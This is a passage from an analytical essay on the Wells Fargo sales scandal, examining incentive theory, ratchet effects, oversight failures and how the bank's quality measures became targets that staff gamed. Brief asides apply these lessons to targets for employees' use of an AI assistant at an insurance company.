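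Account records provide evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. Consultants searched them for accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that bankers might have funded by secretly moving customers' money. The number of these accounts peaked in early 2012 and again, slightly lower, in the third quarter of 2013, before the newspaper reports appeared, and then fell steadily. The publicity therefore probably didn't cause the peak in misconduct, but the records can't show how much of the later fall came from easier goals and how much from closer monitoring.

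### Why rewarding a count produces junk

Economists and management scholars had described the underlying problem long before the scandal. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" argued that organisations reward the wrong thing mainly because they are fascinated by simple, "objective" standards and put too much weight on the parts of a job that are easy to see. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sums up Kerr's argument as "you get what you pay for". A sales report shows new accounts, but not the conversations in which a banker persuades a customer not to open an account.

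Tolstedt understood this in 2004, when she wrote to Stumpf that other banks encouraged staff to sell second accounts and multiple savings accounts, and that anyone who then paid a team on "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble". The directors say she did not follow her own advice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Earlier models mostly dealt with how to make an employee work harder at one task. In theirs, the employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them well. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on the skills in the test and less on curiosity or writing. When the tasks compete for the same time, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

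An employer can encourage good advice in two ways. It can reward advice directly, which is hard because advice is difficult to measure well, or it can reduce the reward for sales, so that a banker who spends half an hour giving advice loses less pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many employees receive fixed pay.

Their theory explains why a banker might neglect his customers, but not why he would forge their signatures. A closely related model in the economist George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) comes closer to explaining the forgery. Baker found that contracts that pay for something other than what the employer wants generally fail to produce the best behaviour, even when the employee doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom applies this reasoning to Wells Fargo in his lecture. Opening a shell account was a second activity that raised the measured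 number, and so the bonus, while producing almost nothing for the bank.

A simple version of the model, which follows the one in Gibbons's survey, shows what happens as the reward grows. The numbers are invented. A banker can put effort into honest sales or junk accounts, and each unit of either adds 1 to the count. A unit of honest effort also adds 1 to the real value produced, while a unit of junk effort subtracts 0.5 because someone will have to close the account and apologise for it. The banker earns a bonus of *b* for each unit on the count.

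The banker's effort on each activity costs him half its square, so each extra bit costs more than the last. He adds effort until the next bit would cost him more than *b*, which happens when his effort on each activity equals *b*. The value he produces is then *b* − 0.5*b* = 0.5*b*. His effort costs 0.5*b*² on each activity, or *b*² in total, so the net value is 0.5*b* − *b*².

| Bonus rate *b* | Honest effort | Junk effort | Count | Net value |
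|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

The bank gains from a small bonus, and it gains most at a rate of 0.25. At 0.5 the gains have disappeared, and beyond that the bank would do better to pay no bonus. The count keeps rising with the bonus, so an executive who looked only at the count would think each increase had worked. Honest sales rise as well, which would make this mistake even easier.

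If junk accounts were impossible, the best rate would be 1 and the net value 0.5, eight times the most the bank can achieve when they are possible. Most of the loss therefore comes from the banker's ability to open junk accounts, and choosing the bonus well recovers little of it. Even if junk accounts did no harm and had a value of zero, the best rate would be only 0.5, because the bank would be paying people to do useless work. Holmstrom cites estimates that the shell accounts earned Wells Fargo just $2.6 million and cost customers about $2.50 each. The damage to the bank's reputation was much larger and came later.

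The model explains junk by a bonus, *b*, but *b* can stand for anything that makes one more sale worth having, including relief from the next phone call or a better chance of keeping one's job. The model is therefore compatible with the directors' view that bonuses mattered less than pressure. At about $2 a sale, the money alone would make *b* small, but the rankings, calls and bad reviews could make it large. A bank that abolished its bonuses but kept the phone calls would have lowered *b* only a little.

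### How last year's junk raised this year's goals

The model covers a single period, but the Community Bank based each year's goals on the previous year's sales, including junk sales. The directors wrote, "The problem built on itself," and regional leaders had warned headquarters about the practice.

This can happen quickly. Suppose customers in a region want 80 new products every year. The region's goal is 100 in the first year and rises by 10 per cent a year, to 110 and then 121. To meet it, staff have to sell 20 junk products in the first year, 30 in the second and 41 in the third. By then the goal has risen by about a fifth, but junk sales have doubled and make up a third of all sales. If the planners had removed the first year's junk before adding 10 per cent, the second goal would have been 88, and staff would have needed only 8 junk sales to reach it.

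False sales grow faster when demand is flat, but they would grow even if customers also wanted 10 per cent more each year. They would rise from 20 to 22 and then to about 24, because the first year's false sales stay in the base for later goals. To get rid of them, either honest demand must grow faster than the goals or someone must take the false sales out of the base.

Economists call it a ratchet effect when good results this year lead to a higher target next year. They usually worry that employees will hold back in good years to keep the next target low, which can make it harder to set the right bonus. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) combined ratchet effects with flawed measures and found that a stronger ratchet may justify a larger bonus, presumably because employees need more encouragement when good results will raise their later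 targets.

Wells Fargo's bankers had less reason to hold back. At least 30 per cent of the Community Bank's employees left in every twelve-month period from 2011 to 2015, and the figure reached 41 per cent at one point. A banker who opened false accounts in March had a good chance of leaving before the next year's goals took effect, and her replacement would have to meet them.

Senior leaders generally took complaints about the goals as attempts to negotiate easier ones. The suspicion had some basis, because people who have to meet a target always have a reason to call it too high. But by September 2012 even a member of the planning team had written that many recent goals were "too aggressive and disconnected from realities" of staffing and productivity. The bank's records of unused accounts could also have helped its leaders judge whether a regional manager's complaint was justified.

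### Why most employees were never caught cheating

Everyone in the branches worked under sales goals, yet the bank dismissed only about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, or 1 per cent of the Community Bank's staff. If the goals caused the fraud, one might expect far more people to commit it. Stumpf and Tolstedt found the figure reassuring when they saw it in November 2013. Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the sales goals, called a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low, and took it as a sign that the bank's employees were more ethical than most people.

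The figure was less comforting than it looked. It left out employees whom the bank hadn't caught, and the directors pointed out that if a bank dismisses 1 per cent of its staff every year, then over several years considerably more than 1 per cent have done something serious enough to lose their jobs.

The directors' view could be right even if most employees did not cheat, which may be the case even with a generous allowance for undetected cheating. Smoking causes lung cancer, though most smokers never develop it. Some branches had enough willing customers to meet their goals honestly, and employees surely differed in how they felt about cheating. In the model above, a banker who minds junk effort twice as much, because he is ashamed or afraid of getting caught, will put half as much effort into it at the same bonus rate.

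The objection does establish that high goals were not enough by themselves to cause the fraud. Employees also learned to cheat from one another. In some branches they learned from current or former managers how to manipulate customer records, and people took these methods with them when they moved. One East Coast branch manager said that he had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as "coming with" an account. A banker under the same pressure in a branch where nobody did this would have had to invent the trick himself, and his colleagues might have reported him.

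### Whether hard goals cause cheating in general

Seven years before the Wells Fargo settlement, researchers were arguing about whether demanding goals lead to dishonesty. Hundreds of experiments had found that people perform better with a specific, challenging goal than when told to do their best. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued that this research had exaggerated the benefits of goals and largely ignored their harms.

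One example from Ordóñez and colleagues closely resembles Wells Fargo. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The chairman later admitted that the goals had helped create the problem. Ordóñez and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment, by two of them and another colleague, in which people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they had only just missed it. A banker who is three accounts short on the last day of the quarter is in a similar position.

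Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who had done most to develop goal-setting theory, replied that the case against goals rested largely on anecdotes. They accepted the experiment on cheating but asked whether its result was "a typical finding". In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that it was not, but thought this was because few studies of goals had given people an opportunity to cheat.

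That is a good answer to the charge that cheating is rare, because an experiment in which nobody can cheat will never find any, but it doesn't show that cheating is common. People know about the Sears and Wells Fargo cases because they went badly, and newspapers would have had no reason to report on a company whose staff met hard goals honestly. The evidence in this exchange shows that hard goals can cause cheating, but not how often they do.

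The two sides disagree less about a case like Wells Fargo than their tone suggests. Locke and Latham had claimed that harder goals improve performance only if people are committed to them, can reach them and have no conflicting goals. Many Wells Fargo branches could not reach theirs honestly, and the bank had also told its bankers to sell only what customers needed. The case therefore falls outside Locke and Latham's conditions, and a defender of goal setting can accept the directors' conclusion without giving up the theory.

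An employer could check an AI target against the same conditions before setting it. If a manager wants thirty queries a week from each claims handler, she needs to know whether a handler's work contains thirty questions worth asking an AI assistant. If it contains only twenty, a handler can meet the target only by typing ten useless queries. If the manager sets next year's target by adding 10 per cent to this year's total, the target will rise to thirty-three and the handler will have to type thirteen useless queries.

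## The view that oversight failed

On the view that oversight failed, Wells Fargo's sales goals were ordinary, and the bank's fault was that nobody with the power to act on the warnings did so. Many companies set sales goals, and some set them too high, but a company can lower them when it sees the damage. The goals can explain why a banker opened a false account, but not why bankers were still doing it fourteen years after the bank fired staff for it in Fort Collins.

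Wells Fargo's independent directors blamed the sales goals for the fraud, but also wrote that nothing is "necessarily pernicious" about sales goals, a sales culture or a decentralised company. House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) puts more weight on control and calls the bank "grossly mismanaged". It argues that after the 2008 financial crisis, other large banks made sure that senior managers could see risks across the whole firm. Wells Fargo had come through the crisis well and kept its divisions separate.

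The best evidence for this view comes from outside the branches. Regulators' later orders covered the illegal repossession of service members' cars, car insurance that customers didn't need and unjustified charges to mortgage customers. Branch sales goals can hardly have caused all of that, so a company-wide weakness seems likely, although other divisions may have had bad targets of their own. The committee's Republicans had a political purpose in blaming regulators under President Obama and praising those under President Trump, but that doesn't change the list of scandals.

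### A division that ran itself

Wells Fargo executives often repeated the phrase "run it like you own it". The bank had inherited this approach from Norwest, where the head of a region was its "king" or "queen". Each division had its own risk and human resources staff, who answered to the head of the division. Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, therefore reported primarily to Tolstedt, whose plans she was supposed to question, and only secondarily to headquarters. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not give the divisions orders. According to the directors, he could only try to "cajole and persuade" Tolstedt.

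Executives favoured this arrangement because they believed that people close to the customers made better decisions, and they thought it had helped the bank survive the 2008 financial crisis. But it meant that headquarters relied on the Community Bank to report on itself.

Headquarters departments also tended to deal with each case separately. Employment lawyers mostly asked what a dismissed employee's lawsuit might cost. When their head requested a breakdown in 2013, all the sales cases from the previous 18 months had settled for less than a million dollars, which made the problem look small. Human resources held records on dismissals, staff turnover and complaints, but nobody combined them.

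The auditors rated the Community Bank's controls on sales misconduct "Effective" in April 2011 and again in December 2013. They later said they were comfortable with the second rating because the bank found violations, investigated them and dismissed the people responsible. By that standard, a rise in dismissals could count only as evidence that the controls were working. The auditors also reviewed the branches' bonus plans in 2012 and judged them adequately balanced, but relied mainly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers.

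The OCC, the bank's main regulator, came to see the failure partly as one of oversight. Its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* named five former executives in January 2020, four of whom had worked in risk, law or audit. In January 2025 the OCC found that Russ Anderson had failed to "credibly challenge" the bonus programme, but it set that decision aside when it settled with her later that year.

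### Where the 2004 warning stopped

In August 2004 a manager in Internal Investigations, which looked into staff misconduct, wrote the memorandum that projected 680 gaming cases that year, up from 63 in 2000. Dismissals had risen about as fast, from 21 to a projected 223. Some of the increase may have come from closer checking, because in 2002 the Community Bank had started new programmes to find suspicious sales.

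The memorandum also explained why employees cheated. They felt, rightly or wrongly, that they could not meet their goals without gaming, and they were afraid of losing their jobs. The bank had been losing unemployment insurance cases brought by people it had dismissed, and judges had disparaged its incentive scheme. Two other banks had greatly reduced such dismissals by revising their schemes. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

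This is close to what the directors concluded in 2017 and what the bank finally did in 2016. The memorandum went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several people in the Community Bank, including its head of sales development. Staff discussed it at a meeting that October, but the directors found no evidence that it went any further. In December a task force on gaming sent its own memorandum, which left out the August findings, to Tolstedt and to Patricia Callahan, then the whole company's head of human resources. Tolstedt heard about gaming from other people, but she may never have seen the August memorandum, which was the clearest early explanation of it.

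### What the chief risk officer could do in 2012

By 2012 the Community Bank's regional leaders were regularly objecting to the sales goals. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast, and her team were among the most outspoken. At a meeting with Tolstedt that August, one participant proposed that the bank stop counting second checking accounts towards sales and bonuses. In 2015 a regional leader was still arguing for this change, partly because "one day we will be asked why" the accounts had ever counted. Tolstedt agreed to a trial in 2016, but the bank abolished sales goals before the trial began.

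Stevens also complained to Loughlin, who was outside the division. Loughlin asked the Community Bank to appear before the executives' risk committee on 11 September 2012 and sent sensible questions in advance, including how managers could tell that the products they sold benefited customers. Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the goals, gave the presentation, which Loughlin remembered as full of jargon, with few figures. The slides did not mention accounts opened without customers' consent. Raphaelson told the committee that the division was keeping mismatches between products and customers within "acceptable tolerance rates".

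Eight days later Loughlin spoke to Stevens's managers, and two of them told him about heavy sales pressure. He suggested they raise it with Stevens and then, if necessary, with Tolstedt. After the meeting Tolstedt phoned Stevens, told her to stop talking to Loughlin and said she needed to "toe the line". Loughlin thought the instruction "ridiculous", but Tolstedt ran the division.

In October Raphaelson wrote to Loughlin that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's remark that low goals reduce performance and high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". Loughlin wondered in reply whether branches should have revenue targets instead, and added that he was "just thinking out loud". When Loughlin invited the division's head of human resources to discuss staff turnover with the risk committee, Tolstedt objected and he postponed the discussion. The head of human resources appeared before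 the committee the following June.

Tolstedt clearly tried to keep bad news inside her division, but she didn't entirely succeed. By the autumn of 2012 the chief risk officer had heard from employees about the pressure they were under and suspected it was producing bad sales. He lacked the authority to change the goals, and he did not take the matter to the board until early 2014.

### Why 1 per cent sounded like good news

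Stumpf asked for the number of dismissals after the first Los Angeles Times article in October 2013. It was about 1,000 a year, or 1 per cent of the Community Bank's staff. He still found that figure reassuring in May 2015, two weeks after Los Angeles sued the bank. He wrote to Sloan that "only around 1%" of employees lost their jobs for gaming and concluded, "This is not systemic." He later told the directors' lawyers that 1 per cent was too high.

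The share of staff dismissed is a poor guide to how many customers were affected. The bank's consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, that bankers might have funded without permission. If the 5,300 or so employees dismissed over roughly the same period had opened all of them, each would have opened almost 290. Many of the accounts may have been genuine, but even if only a tenth were false, that would be about 29 per dismissed employee. Either 1 per cent of staff could have harmed a great many people, or the bank was failing to catch most of those responsible.

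Other executives disagreed about the same number. The chief operational risk officer considered it low and stable. Callahan did not think it was a "disaster" for a business of that size, partly because it included minor offences. Loughlin and Hope Hardison, the head of human resources by then, were alarmed when the Community Bank gave them the figure at a meeting in April 2014. Tolstedt called Hardison afterwards and accused her of "bullying" Community Bank staff. Hardison had received a table with similar figures fourteen months before the meeting, but she did not recall reading it in detail.

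The bank's insurance also encouraged executives to treat each case as the fault of an individual. National banks must insure themselves against dishonest employees, and the policy doesn't cover anyone already known to have committed certain dishonest acts, so the bank had to dismiss such people. In 2002, the bank found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had been gaming. Dismissing everyone involved would have removed most of the branch's tellers and bankers, so Wells Fargo dismissed some of them and obtained an exception from the insurer for others. Stumpf knew about the case, which was hard to reconcile with his belief that the trouble came from a few bad employees.

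### What the board's risk committee heard

Before 2014, management did not list sales misconduct among the notable risks it reported to the board. The board's audit committee had received references to gaming since at least 2002, but they appeared in long quarterly packages alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. In February 2014, after the Los Angeles Times published its longer investigation, management listed sales practices as a "High" risk. A year later it lowered the rating to "Medium".

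By then Loughlin had come to think the Community Bank was improving. He told Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee, that there was a "good story" on sales practices. He had some grounds, because allegations of misconduct had fallen since the end of 2013. But nobody on his staff was specifically responsible for the risk until 2015.

Los Angeles filed its lawsuit in May 2015, and Hernandez asked for a full presentation on the 19th. Stumpf told the people preparing it that the committee would want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed and how many accounts its staff had opened improperly. A revised draft said that about 1 per cent of employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct in 2013 and again in 2014. The participants in a phone call about the draft deleted that figure, and none of the people the directors' lawyers interviewed could remember why.

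The directors think Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, probably argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of Internal Investigations had defended it, and his group had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The committee instead heard about a single investigation that had led to 230 dismissals, less than a tenth of the total. Its threshold for identifying offenders was 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers in three months, so it would miss anyone who cheated less often. Several board members left the meeting thinking the problem involved 200 or 300 people, mostly in Southern California.

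The board says it first learned of the 5,300 dismissals over five years from the settlements of September 2016. However, its audit committee had received accurate figures for two of those years in May 2016, 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015. By the time of the settlements, some directors had therefore known for four months that the problem was much larger than 230 people.

The Department of Justice says that the OCC also received information, during examinations in February and May 2015, that understated both the pressure on staff and the extent of the misconduct. But regulators had other sources of information. According to the House Financial Services Committee Republicans, the OCC had identified problems with the bank's sales practices as early as 2009, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began its review four days after Los Angeles sued, almost seventeen months after the newspaper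 published its long investigation.

### How suspect accounts could add so little to the ratio

The fraud was almost invisible in the cross-sell ratio. The directors' consultants recalculated the ratio without three groups of products: checking and savings accounts that customers had never put money into, accounts that bankers might have funded by secretly moving money, and credit cards that customers might not have authorised. Removing these products lowered the ratio, which was about 6 products per household, by at most 0.04 in any quarter between 2011 and mid-2015. A drop of 0.04 is one product for every 25 households. The recalculation changed the direction of the trend in only two quarters.

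The consultants looked only for particular kinds of suspect account, so their result need not conflict with the finding of the Community Bank's leaders, who counted unused products of every kind. The leaders found that up to a tenth of the products in the ratio, or about fifteen for every 25 households, had gone unused for a year. The consultants left out debit cards, as well as accounts that customers had agreed to, paid money into and then abandoned. Employees also ordered debit cards without permission, so fraud may have added more than 0.04 to the ratio.

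The rest of the explanation is how long each product stayed in the count. An unfunded account stayed for about 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay for up to four years. Suppose bankers open 100 empty checking accounts and issue 100 debit cards that go unused every month, and the bank closes the accounts after three months and the cards after 48. Once the totals settle, the count includes 300 empty accounts and 4,800 unused cards. The cards add sixteen times as much to the ratio as the accounts, even though bankers made the same number of bad sales of each.

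Bad sales could therefore keep the ratio high long after bankers had stopped making them. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Tolstedt, her team recognised this in the summer of 2015, when they found that the ratio still included many inactive products from the years with the most misconduct.

An adoption dashboard can have the same defect. If the insurance company counts claims handlers as users for twelve months after they last open its AI assistant, a handler who tried it once in January still counts in December. If it counts only people who opened the assistant this week, she is no longer counted within days. In a company with 400 handlers, a few who type pointless queries would hardly affect either number.

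### What the bank told investors about the ratio

The Community Bank's leaders also controlled which products counted toward the ratio and when they were removed. In 2013 they quietly added money-transfer accounts. The SEC alleges that the division, with Tolstedt's approval, sometimes delayed removing unused accounts until the removal would coincide with something that raised the ratio. Late in 2013 she told senior managers that products customers didn't use should drop out automatically or "never get into the count".

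At a conference in May 2014, an analyst told Tolstedt that the ratio seemed to be growing at its slowest rate in a couple of decades. Tolstedt attributed the slowdown to customers closing savings certificates, customers refinancing their homes, and new households starting with only a few products. She also said the bank could still reach eight products per household. The Department of Justice says that she had no evidence that two of her three explanations mattered much that year, and that she knew sales were slowing partly because the bank was trying to stop misconduct.

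In late December 2014 the SEC's staff wrote to ask how the bank calculated the ratio and whether the method had changed in the past five years. Tolstedt forwarded the letter, marked "FOR YOUR EYES ONLY", to two trusted deputies. The misleading definition first appeared in their reply to the SEC two weeks later, which said that the ratio covered products "used" by customers. The bank then put the same word in its annual report. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020) found that the bank wanted to keep investors relying on the ratio and to avoid the damage that the truth might do to its reputation.

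Tolstedt's team then developed the "active" ratio, which counted only products in use. The SEC says they showed it in January 2016 to Stumpf and the chief operating officer, a post Sloan then held. For August 2015, the published ratio was 6.13 and the active ratio was 5.17. Leaving out unused products lowered the ratio by more than this difference of 0.96, because the active ratio also used a new definition of a household, which by itself would have raised the ratio.

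Debit cards accounted for much of the gap. They made up 29 per cent of the products counted, and 30 per cent of the cards were inactive in any given month, so inactive cards came to almost 9 per cent of the total. Some of those cards would have been back in use a month later. The share of products that were inactive therefore depends on how long a product must go unused to count as inactive, and the team's own estimates ranged from about 10 to 20 per cent.

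The team planned to publish the active ratio at an investor conference in May 2016, and expected it to start growing sooner than the old one. In February they removed the word "inactive" from their drafts because they feared investors would connect it with the scandal. In March they changed "active cross-sell" to "dynamic cross-sell". By the conference they had dropped the new ratio.

These details come from allegations against Tolstedt, who invoked her right not to incriminate herself when the SEC questioned her. But the Department of Justice's account, which the bank accepted, confirms that the bank developed an active ratio and withheld it from investors. If the SEC's dates are right, the failure also extended above Tolstedt's division, because Stumpf and the chief operating officer had seen the lower figure a month before the bank published an annual report that gave the ratio as 6.11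 and still described the products as "used". The SEC (2020) charged Stumpf as well with misleading investors, and he settled.

### Whether the board judged itself fairly

Much of the evidence about what the board knew comes from the board itself. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the directors' report largely ignored their own part in the scandal, and noted that the Los Angeles Times had called the report a "whitewash". The audit committee had been receiving reports of sales misconduct since 2002, and in 2004 the board had refused an investment firm's request to review executive pay in response to concerns about abusive loan sales. The directors hadn't proposed that any director resign or return any pay.

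The membership of the committee that ran the investigation gives her criticism some support. Two of its four members were Hernandez, who had chaired the risk committee, and Stephen Sanger, who had been the board's lead independent director. The report describes Hernandez repeatedly challenging Tolstedt, and both men telling Stumpf in December 2015 that Tolstedt could no longer lead the Community Bank. This may be true, but they were overseeing an investigation into events they had taken part in, while shareholders were suing the directors.

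The report does say that the board should have centralised risk control earlier, demanded detailed plans instead of accepting management's assurances, and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. These are real admissions, but the second concerns the period from February 2014 and the third the period from October 2015. The report criticises the board much less for the preceding decade. It says that the audit committee's main job was to oversee the accounts, which sales misconduct did not seem to affect, and that the committee's papers never marked the misconduct as needing special attention.

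The Department of Justice supports the directors' main defence, that the Community Bank's leaders misled them about the extent and cause of the problem. But the board was also slow to act on what it did know. In February 2016, when several directors already doubted Tolstedt, Stumpf urged the board's pay committee to treat all his senior executives alike. Some members objected, but the committee accepted his recommendation. By 2019 nobody was hiding the scandal from the board, yet *Uniquely Flawed* reports that Karen Peetz, who had joined in 2017 and chaired the risk committee, resigned that year partly because her colleagues would not hold management accountable.

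### Whether stronger controls could have left the goals in place

Better oversight would almost certainly have ended the fraud sooner, but probably only if it had led the bank to change the goals. The bank got better at detecting misconduct over the years, and for most of that time the main result was more dismissals. The investigator who wrote the 2004 memorandum and the regional leaders who protested in 2012 wanted the bank to change what it asked of its staff. The directors likewise concluded that the only definitive remedy was to stop using sales goals to pressure people.

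The failure of oversight therefore explains why the scandal lasted so long better than it explains how it began. The two other banks in the 2004 memorandum had similar trouble with their incentive schemes and revised them. Wells Fargo had the same evidence but kept its sales goals for another twelve years. In the summer of 2015, Stumpf himself challenged Tolstedt to try running the division without them. More than a year later, five days after the settlements had made the scandal national news, the bank announced that it would abolish them.

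## Whether adding quality measures would have helped

Adding a quality measure meant to identify sales with no real value would have been a milder remedy than abolishing the sales goals.

The three explanations of the scandal give different answers about whether quality measures would have helped. If managers had mistaken the number for the strategy, seeing a second number might have helped them remember the difference, as the experiments with several measures suggest. If bankers cheated because they couldn't meet their goals honestly, a second target would have been one more thing to fake. If the trouble was that nobody acted on the warnings, a new warning would have helped only if someone with power over the goals had been forced to respond to it.

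Wells Fargo did add quality measures, although people often describe it as having relied on a single measure. The Community Bank began tracking whether new accounts received any money in 2002, the year of the Fort Collins dismissals. Its bonus plans for bankers included profit and a customer experience score called "11 Ways to WOW!", and sales made up only a third of what district managers needed for their bonuses. In 2012 it added a quality report card. Tolstedt had recommended this kind of mixture to Stumpf in 2004, warning that a bank looking at "one metric alone" was asking for "low value, unfunded bad cross sell", but the Community Bank got such sales even with several metrics.

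### How the Rolling Funding Rate became a target

The bank's main quality measure was the Rolling Funding Rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts in which someone had deposited more than a trivial sum. A customer who wants an account will usually put money in it. But some accounts that were sold honestly also stay empty. A member of the planning team compared this to buying a bread maker and never using it, and admitted that the bank would find it hard to tell those customers from the ones who should never have been sold the account.

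For years the rate was a fair warning. Wells Fargo's independent directors report that it fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. The share of new accounts that stayed empty rose from about one in ten to more than one in five, while the division raised its sales plans almost every year. In September 2012 the rate was about 71 per cent in Florida, which Shelley Freeman ran by then. The division's overall rate began to recover in 2013 and passed 95 per cent by 2016.

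In 2010 district managers risked a smaller bonus if their rate of funded accounts fell below 85 per cent. Pam Conboy, the head of the Arizona region, told one of her district managers that the team should work within the bank's guideline of 87.5 per cent, and mentioned the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". She meant that a branch with no empty accounts had probably passed up some sales. The guideline left room for one empty account for every seven funded ones, so a measure intended to discourage empty accounts had become an allowance for them.

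Her reasoning has some merit, since a lender that never makes a bad loan is probably turning away good borrowers. But a lender loses money on each bad loan, which limits how many it will accept. A Wells Fargo branch could instead gain from an empty account, because in 2012 the bank was still paying incentives on some accounts that never received any money.

### Two targets and one way to meet both

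Suppose a branch opens 800 accounts in a quarter and customers put money into 616 of them, or 77 per cent. The manager wants to reach 87.5 per cent. She can have her bankers open 96 fewer empty accounts, which leaves 616 funded accounts out of 704, but then the branch may miss its sales goal. Or the bankers can open all 800 and make sure another 84 receive a deposit. That meets both targets, and the bankers can do it without the customers by moving the money themselves.

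Bankers did this often enough that the practice had a name, simulated funding. They usually transferred money from another of the customer's accounts, but some deposited their own money and then withdrew it. One investigation file describes a policy under which a banker received credit for a new account only once it held $100, so the same $100 could in principle have funded one account after another.

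The combination of sales and funding targets gave bankers a reason to simulate funding. The sales goal was their main reason to open false accounts, which they could have left empty if the bank had not also judged them on funding. Some of the employees the bank caught moving money said the quality thresholds had prompted them to do it.

The quality measure may even have made the fraud worse for customers. Accounts that stayed empty rarely cost them money, since only 1.7 per cent incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. Moving money into a false account from one the customer was using made the false account look like a good sale, but it could also lead to fees.

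Los Angeles shows how misleading the funding rate could be. After 2009 the region's rate was consistently better than the division's, yet Los Angeles and Orange County had more suspected simulated funding than any other region, both in total and per employee. When the directors' consultants removed the suspect accounts, the trends in the region's rate remained the same, so faking doesn't explain most of the improvement. More customers there were probably putting money into their accounts while a minority of bankers faked deposits, and an average for the whole region could not reveal the faking.

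The rise to 95 per cent is also hard to interpret. By the end of 2013 the bank had made the rate part of its bankers' pay plans, which gave them more reason to fake deposits. But suspected simulated funding was by then falling, so the recovery looks largely genuine, at least until mid-2015, when those data end. Easier goals and closer monitoring may explain it just as well as the new pay plans.

### How staff kept customers out of the surveys

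Branch staff could influence who was asked to complete customer surveys, even though surveys ought to be harder to manipulate because the answers come from people outside the bank. One branch manager falsified phone numbers and told her employees to do the same, and the bank lost the real numbers of at least 192 customers. Elsewhere, employees replaced a customer's email address with their own.

Bankers can quickly raise a satisfaction score by changing the phone numbers on file for unhappy customers, so that surveys don't reach them. If ten of a branch's 100 customers are angry about accounts they never wanted, a survey that reaches everyone will find 90 per cent satisfied. If bankers change the phone numbers of those ten, the survey will reach only the other 90 and find 100 per cent satisfied.

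The Department of Justice found that millions of customers' accounts had a Wells Fargo email address, a generic and incorrect phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. Bankers may have entered some of these as shortcuts when a customer gave no details, but a survey that relied on them would still not have reached the customer.

In his May 2015 email to Sloan, Stumpf wrote that about two-thirds of the people dismissed for gaming had been "gaming the monitoring of the system", for example by changing phone numbers. He seems to have found this comforting, because it meant that most of them had not forced products on anyone. But the surveys were one of his main reasons for trusting the Community Bank, and the employees gaming the monitoring were distorting them. His two-thirds figure may also have been too high, since 39 per cent of allegations of sales misconduct between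 2008 and early 2016 concerned products sold without the customer's consent, though the proportion among dismissals may have been different.

### What separates a check from another target

The bank's experience suggests asking whether anyone's pay depends on a quality measure, who collects it, whether the people it covers can change it, and whether a bad result stops anything.

| Measure | Did pay depend on it? | Who collected it? | Could branch staff alter it? | What did a bad reading stop? |
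|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Funding Rate | Yes, for district managers from 2010 and for bankers by the end of 2013 | The Community Bank | Yes, by moving money | Part of a bonus, but not the sales drive |
| Customer surveys | Yes | The bank | Yes, by changing contact details | Part of a bonus |
| Quality report card | Yes, for district managers by the end of 2013 | A unit inside the Community Bank | In part | Part of a bonus |
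| Consultants' search for simulated funding | No | An outside firm | Not once the search had begun | Nothing at the time, because it came too late |

The report card shows that adding measures doesn't solve the problem. It covered customers' signatures, whether customers activated their products, account closures, duplicate products and the Rolling Funding Rate. Employees already knew how to forge signatures, activate debit cards with invented PINs and simulate funding. Closures and duplicates were harder to disguise, so the card was probably an improvement. But the unit that ran the card belonged to the division whose sales were being checked.

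Independence was not enough either. The bank's auditors worked outside the Community Bank and had access to information about sales misconduct, but they did not think finding its root cause was part of their job.

The search for simulated funding came closest to a real check. In 2015 the bank hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to search account records for transfers that customers might not have made, which produced the list of about 1.5 million suspect accounts. Nobody's pay had depended on the results, and bankers could not change four years of past transactions. But the search worked partly because bankers hadn't prepared for it. If their bonuses had depended on passing, they would have learned to vary the sums they transferred and leave the money in the accounts for longer.

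The bank could have looked sooner, because Raphaelson, who oversaw the goals, had received information that certain locations had many accounts that were empty or held money only briefly.

Before 2010 the funding rate was accurate, as far as anyone can tell, but senior leaders let it fall. Once pay depended on it, people responded, partly by faking it. The bank might have avoided both problems by tying the funding rate to sales goals instead of to bankers' pay. It could have ruled that whenever a region's rate fell below 85 per cent, its sales goal would stop rising until someone outside the division had found out why. Some bankers might then have welcomed a low rate, or even arranged one, in the hope of an easier goal, but a mistaken pause in sales growth would have done much less harm than what happened.

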